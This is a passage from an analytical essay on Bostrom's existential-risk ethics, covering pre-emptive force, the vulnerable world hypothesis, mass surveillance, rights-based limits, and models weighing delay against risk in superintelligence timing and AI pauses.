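Bostrom also wanted an international framework for reducing existential risk, ideally one that shares the costs fairly. Besides sharing costs, a framework is needed because one country can endanger everyone by continuing with a destructive kind of nanotechnology that most others have outlawed. Paying the last few countries to join may not work. Suppose a treaty is worth $100 billion to the world and needs 20 signatures. If each country refuses to sign for less than $10 billion, the total is $200 billion, and the treaty fails even though all of them would be better off with it.

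For such cases, Bostrom argued that states should be ready to use force as a last resort. He imagined that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects atom by atom. It is much easier to use assemblers to make robots that would eat the biosphere than to build a defence against them. Most of the underlying research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. He thought the only option would be to stop the technology from spreading until the defences were ready. A powerful country or a coalition could then attack a state that refused controls, under these conditions:

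- Failing to act would, with high probability, lead to existential catastrophe.
- The controls limit the uses of the technology temporarily and come with thorough monitoring. They need not ban it.
- Other countries have tried to persuade the state to join, and all their efforts have failed.
- The attack is strong enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and no stronger than necessary.

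He added that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions. Even if the state had not started any violence, Bostrom would treat its decision to go ahead without adequate controls as "an act of aggression", since it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted democracies to discuss this in advance, because waiting for a demonstration of the danger would be too risky.

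These conditions are strict, mainly because of the first. Bostrom stipulates in the thought experiment that attack is easier than defence, but a real government would have to infer this from disputed evidence, often about a rival it already had reasons to attack.

The problem gets worse when several states could act alone. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom describes the "unilateralist's curse". If enough people can each take an unwise action, such as publishing a weapon's design, one of them will probably misjudge it and go ahead. The same reasoning applies to pre-emptive attacks. Suppose ten states could attack, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it must. The chance that at least one attacks by mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If three of the ten had to agree and their errors were independent, it would be about 1 per cent. Allies who read the same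 intelligence reports tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller, but it is still a good reason to add to Bostrom's list a requirement that states decide jointly.

### The urn of inventions

In 2019, Bostrom generalised the assembler example by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

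Bostrom illustrated a black ball by asking what would have happened if people could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but the secret would still have got out. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom considers this luck, since nobody knew bombs would be hard to make before doing the physics.

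The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

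| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer |
| 2b | Many people each gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global warming several times as severe as ours |
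| 0 | People use a technology in good faith and it has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

The Castle Bravo test in 1954 is a milder precedent for Type 0. American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the explosion reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

Stopping technological development altogether would prevent all four types, but Bostrom rejects this because it would itself be permanent stagnation. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help surprisingly little with type 1. He estimates that halving it might lower the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range spanning three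 to six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the range.

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. In a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is moving in the direction Bostrom fears. Hanson has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, as people often claim. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, as in the legal saying "bad cases make bad law". The lack of such data doesn't refute the hypothesis, since one discovery could be enough, but it leaves the probability resting mostly on thought experiments. Bostrom says the strength of his argument for surveillance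 is roughly proportional to that probability.

### Watching everybody

Bostrom illustrates effective policing with a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the annual cost per person were $140.

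Bostrom doubts that governments would have enough time to act if they waited until a specific danger appeared. The superpowers spent decades under the threat of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, while a blogger could explain how to misuse a new biology paper within a week of its publication. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

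Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to impose totalitarian rule. It could protect dictators from rebellion and make everyone else cautious and conventional. A world government would create a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Domestic surveillance also does little about type 2a vulnerabilities and might make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with great control over their populations. One possible safeguard is to require several independent bodies to approve any use of the recordings. Bostrom declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

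Bostrom's own framework gives a reason to be warier of surveillance than he is in the 2019 paper. He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade. Humanity would probably recover from most disasters of this size. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills 15 per cent of 8 billion people and, if it happens, a 1 per cent chance that humanity never recovers. The existential risk from the attack is then 0.1 per cent. If surveillance prevented every such attack but had a 1 per cent chance of leading to permanent tyranny, it would multiply existential risk by ten. Maxipok would therefore count against surveillance, and the strongest argument for it would be the 120 million present lives it would save in expectation.

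The result reverses if most attacks would end in extinction, or if governments would otherwise build a worse system later in a panic. Bostrom himself raises the second possibility, saying that a careful project in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely by replacing a reckless one. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines. These measures restrict freedom much less and are easy to reverse.

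### Whether the stakes could justify anything

Bostrom's calculation at least counts permanent tyranny as a harm, but it gives little weight to other terrible acts. On his lowest estimate of 10^16 future lives, lowering existential risk by one in a million is worth 10^10 lives, more than the number of people now alive. If a government could achieve this only by killing a billion innocent people, the calculation alone would justify killing them. With stakes this large, almost any harm seems permissible if it slightly reduces the risk.

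Bostrom first answers that maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so it can give way to a prohibition on killing. But he doesn't say how much weight other moral aims have, and in the assembler case he says that the need to save humanity overrides the normal prohibition on violating another country's sovereignty. This leaves unclear which other prohibitions would give way, and at what level of risk.

Another, more practical answer is that leaders who would gain power from an emergency have a reason to invent one, and honest officials make mistakes. Suppose that in a given decade there is a 1 per cent chance of an emergency that requires extreme measures and, if none occurs, a 10 per cent chance of a convincing false alarm. Then only about one alarm in eleven is real. A policy of taking extreme measures at every alarm would do great harm about ten times for each time it was needed, and would attract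 the people most likely to abuse it. This is a strong argument for distrusting such calculations in politics, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with killing a billion people if the calculation were correct.

The danger of permanent tyranny is a further reason for restraint. It is a strong argument against world dictatorships and permanent surveillance, but it doesn't rule out a massacre from which humanity recovers.

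Limits based on rights would directly protect the people a policy might kill. On the strictest version, a government may never kill innocent people to reduce a risk to others. It would have to refuse even the attack in Bostrom's assembler case if bystanders would die, and few people would accept human extinction to avoid those deaths. A more moderate version lets a government override rights when the alternative is disastrous, very likely and otherwise unavoidable. Bostrom's 2002 conditions come close to this, since they require a high probability of catastrophe and the failure of every peaceful method. Killing a billion people for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would fail this test, no matter how many future lives were at stake. Expected value can't set this limit, because it treats a tiny chance of saving 10^16 lives as equivalent to saving a much smaller number for certain.

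Rights would also affect how governments act once an emergency is real. Bostrom predicts that, after easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that ratio would mean about 800,000 innocent prisoners worldwide. Someone who takes rights seriously might reluctantly accept some detention, but would insist on hearings, time limits, decent conditions and compensation. An expected value calculation would include these protections only if they improved the result.

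The moderate view has a problem too, because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If a 50 per cent chance of extinction justifies an attack and a one-in-a-million chance doesn't, there is no obvious point in between where the answer should change. A donor can still use the view to rule out the clearest cases, and nearly everything she might fund is far from the threshold.

### How much delay a percentage point is worth

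Delaying a technology is usually less violent than any of this, but it can cost more lives. For a totalist, the exchange rate that Bostrom gave in 2003, ten million years of delay per percentage point of risk, is a minimum. Suppose the usable future lasts T years, each equally good, and humanity reaches it with probability p. Its expected value is then pT. A precaution that delays the start by d years and raises the probability by Δ changes this to (p + Δ)(T − d), which is an improvement if

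d < T × Δ/(p + Δ)

With T at a billion years, raising the probability from 99 to 100 per cent is worth a delay of up to ten million years. Raising it from 49 to 50 per cent is worth a delay of up to 20 million years, because the expected loss from delay is smaller when the future is less likely to happen.

No real decision involves delays of this length, because other dangers continue while people wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as a year of background risk would lower it. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year,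 a totalist should wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1 per cent. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, the wait should be only about eight years.

In 2002, Bostrom used background risk to argue for getting superintelligence early. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually in any case, and that superintelligence could then help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the period between dangerous nanotechnology and a defence against it. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless people wanted to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make easier.

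Suppose each technology carries a 10 per cent risk, but superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, humanity survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the figure is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. The 2002 argument for developing superintelligence first fails if researchers would use the extra time to bring the risk from superintelligence below 2 per cent, because developing nanotechnology first would then be safer.

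### People who die while they wait

A totalist regrets delay mostly because of background risk, but people alive today have a more immediate reason to mind, because many of them will die before a late technology arrives. In 2003, Bostrom noted that this matters if there is even a small chance, such as 1 per cent, that advanced technology would let present people live for an extremely long time. A totalist should still choose safety over speed whenever they conflict, but someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

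Bostrom's 2026 working paper puts numbers on this. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

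(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the best waiting time if the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

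| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

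In the first row, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months. People in the model die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, so about 1 per cent of them would die during a delay of that length and miss their chance of a very long life. For a totalist who assumes a billion-year future and no background risk, the same reduction was worth a delay of at least ten million years.

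The figure of five months is probably too low even on Bostrom's own terms. A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan but implies that far too many people die soon, because most deaths come in old age. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the population. At that rate, a percentage point of risk is worth about 16 months of delay, and the best wait for an initial risk of 20 per cent in the first row rises from eight months to roughly ten years. With this correction, the very short delays are no longer best, but his conclusion that present people shouldn't wait for near-perfect safety still holds.

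Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once people can study a system capable of superintelligence, and then to slow down again. He therefore often recommends developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, developers who can test the system should launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but not reliably a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They are also useless if the people in charge won't delay a launch after a failure.

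People would choose different launch dates. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little time to wait and little to lose, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch.

None of this is Bostrom's verdict on what the world should do. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk too, but set that analysis aside because of length. He also appears to have written a reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion saying that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

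### Faster growth in exchange for risk

People might also accept some risk from AI because it would make them richer. According to Bostrom, the economist Charles Jones modelled this choice in 2024. In Jones's model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

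As a simplified example, suppose the AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year at a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and people can switch it off at any time and keep their gains. Another year of growth is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual income. If they now value it at six times their income, the risk is currently worth taking.

If doubling someone's income halves the value of an additional pound to her, it takes 40 years of growth before a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. By then, incomes have risen about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If doubling her income cuts that value to a quarter, people reach that point after only four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4 per cent. Both assumptions sound reasonable, so a government is unlikely to be able to decide how much risk to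 accept from economics alone.

Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Extra income quickly loses its value for someone who is already rich, but extra years of healthy life may not. For example, if AI would double everyone's remaining lifespan, a 50 per cent risk of immediate death would leave life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom's 2026 figures are so high because he assumes lifespans would increase 35-fold. Governments that think AI will mainly bring economic growth should therefore be much more cautious than his tables suggest.

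### Proposals to pause or pace AI

Recent proposals for slowing AI development combine arguments from existential risk with others that don't depend on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its case mainly on expert warnings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The proposal adds that companies worried about these dangers keep racing because of a collective action problem.

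The collective action argument would apply equally to a race that risked only large, recoverable accidents. Even the risk of extinction is a reason for concern to someone who doesn't care about future generations, since a 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths. Future generations matter more for deciding how long a delay should be. At the present rate, 800 million people die of all causes in about 13 years. If superintelligence would end most of those deaths, someone who counts only present people should refuse to wait much longer than 13 years to remove a 10 per cent risk, while a totalist should be willing to wait until background risk makes further delay dangerous. If superintelligence wouldn't extend lives, the two would disagree much less.

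Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI because they consider disaster almost certain. Their position doesn't require totalism, because even in Bostrom's person-affecting model, people should never launch advanced AI if the risk is 99 per cent and research can't reduce it. If research cut the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the same model would be after about 16 years. They therefore disagree with Bostrom largely about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research can progress.

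*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers whether a single laboratory should pause development. A month's pause gives researchers time to make later development safer, but existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. Suppose the rest of the development path carries a 6 per cent risk, a month of research would remove a twentieth of it, and existing systems carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a month. Pausing then removes 0.3 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1. Once the remaining risk falls below 2 per cent, further pauses add more risk than they remove. The calculation works for any kind of harm, so a laboratory could use it without taking a position on extinction. It assumes that the laboratory resumes the same path after the pause. This becomes less realistic as computing power grows, because the laboratory will have more of it when it resumes.

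Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, secret military programmes, and enforcement that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban, which in his framework could itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from superintelligence from 10 to 5 per cent but had a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent. The probability of an OK outcome would be 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without the pause. Maxipok would favour this pause, but would reject it if the chance of its becoming permanent were above about 5 per cent.
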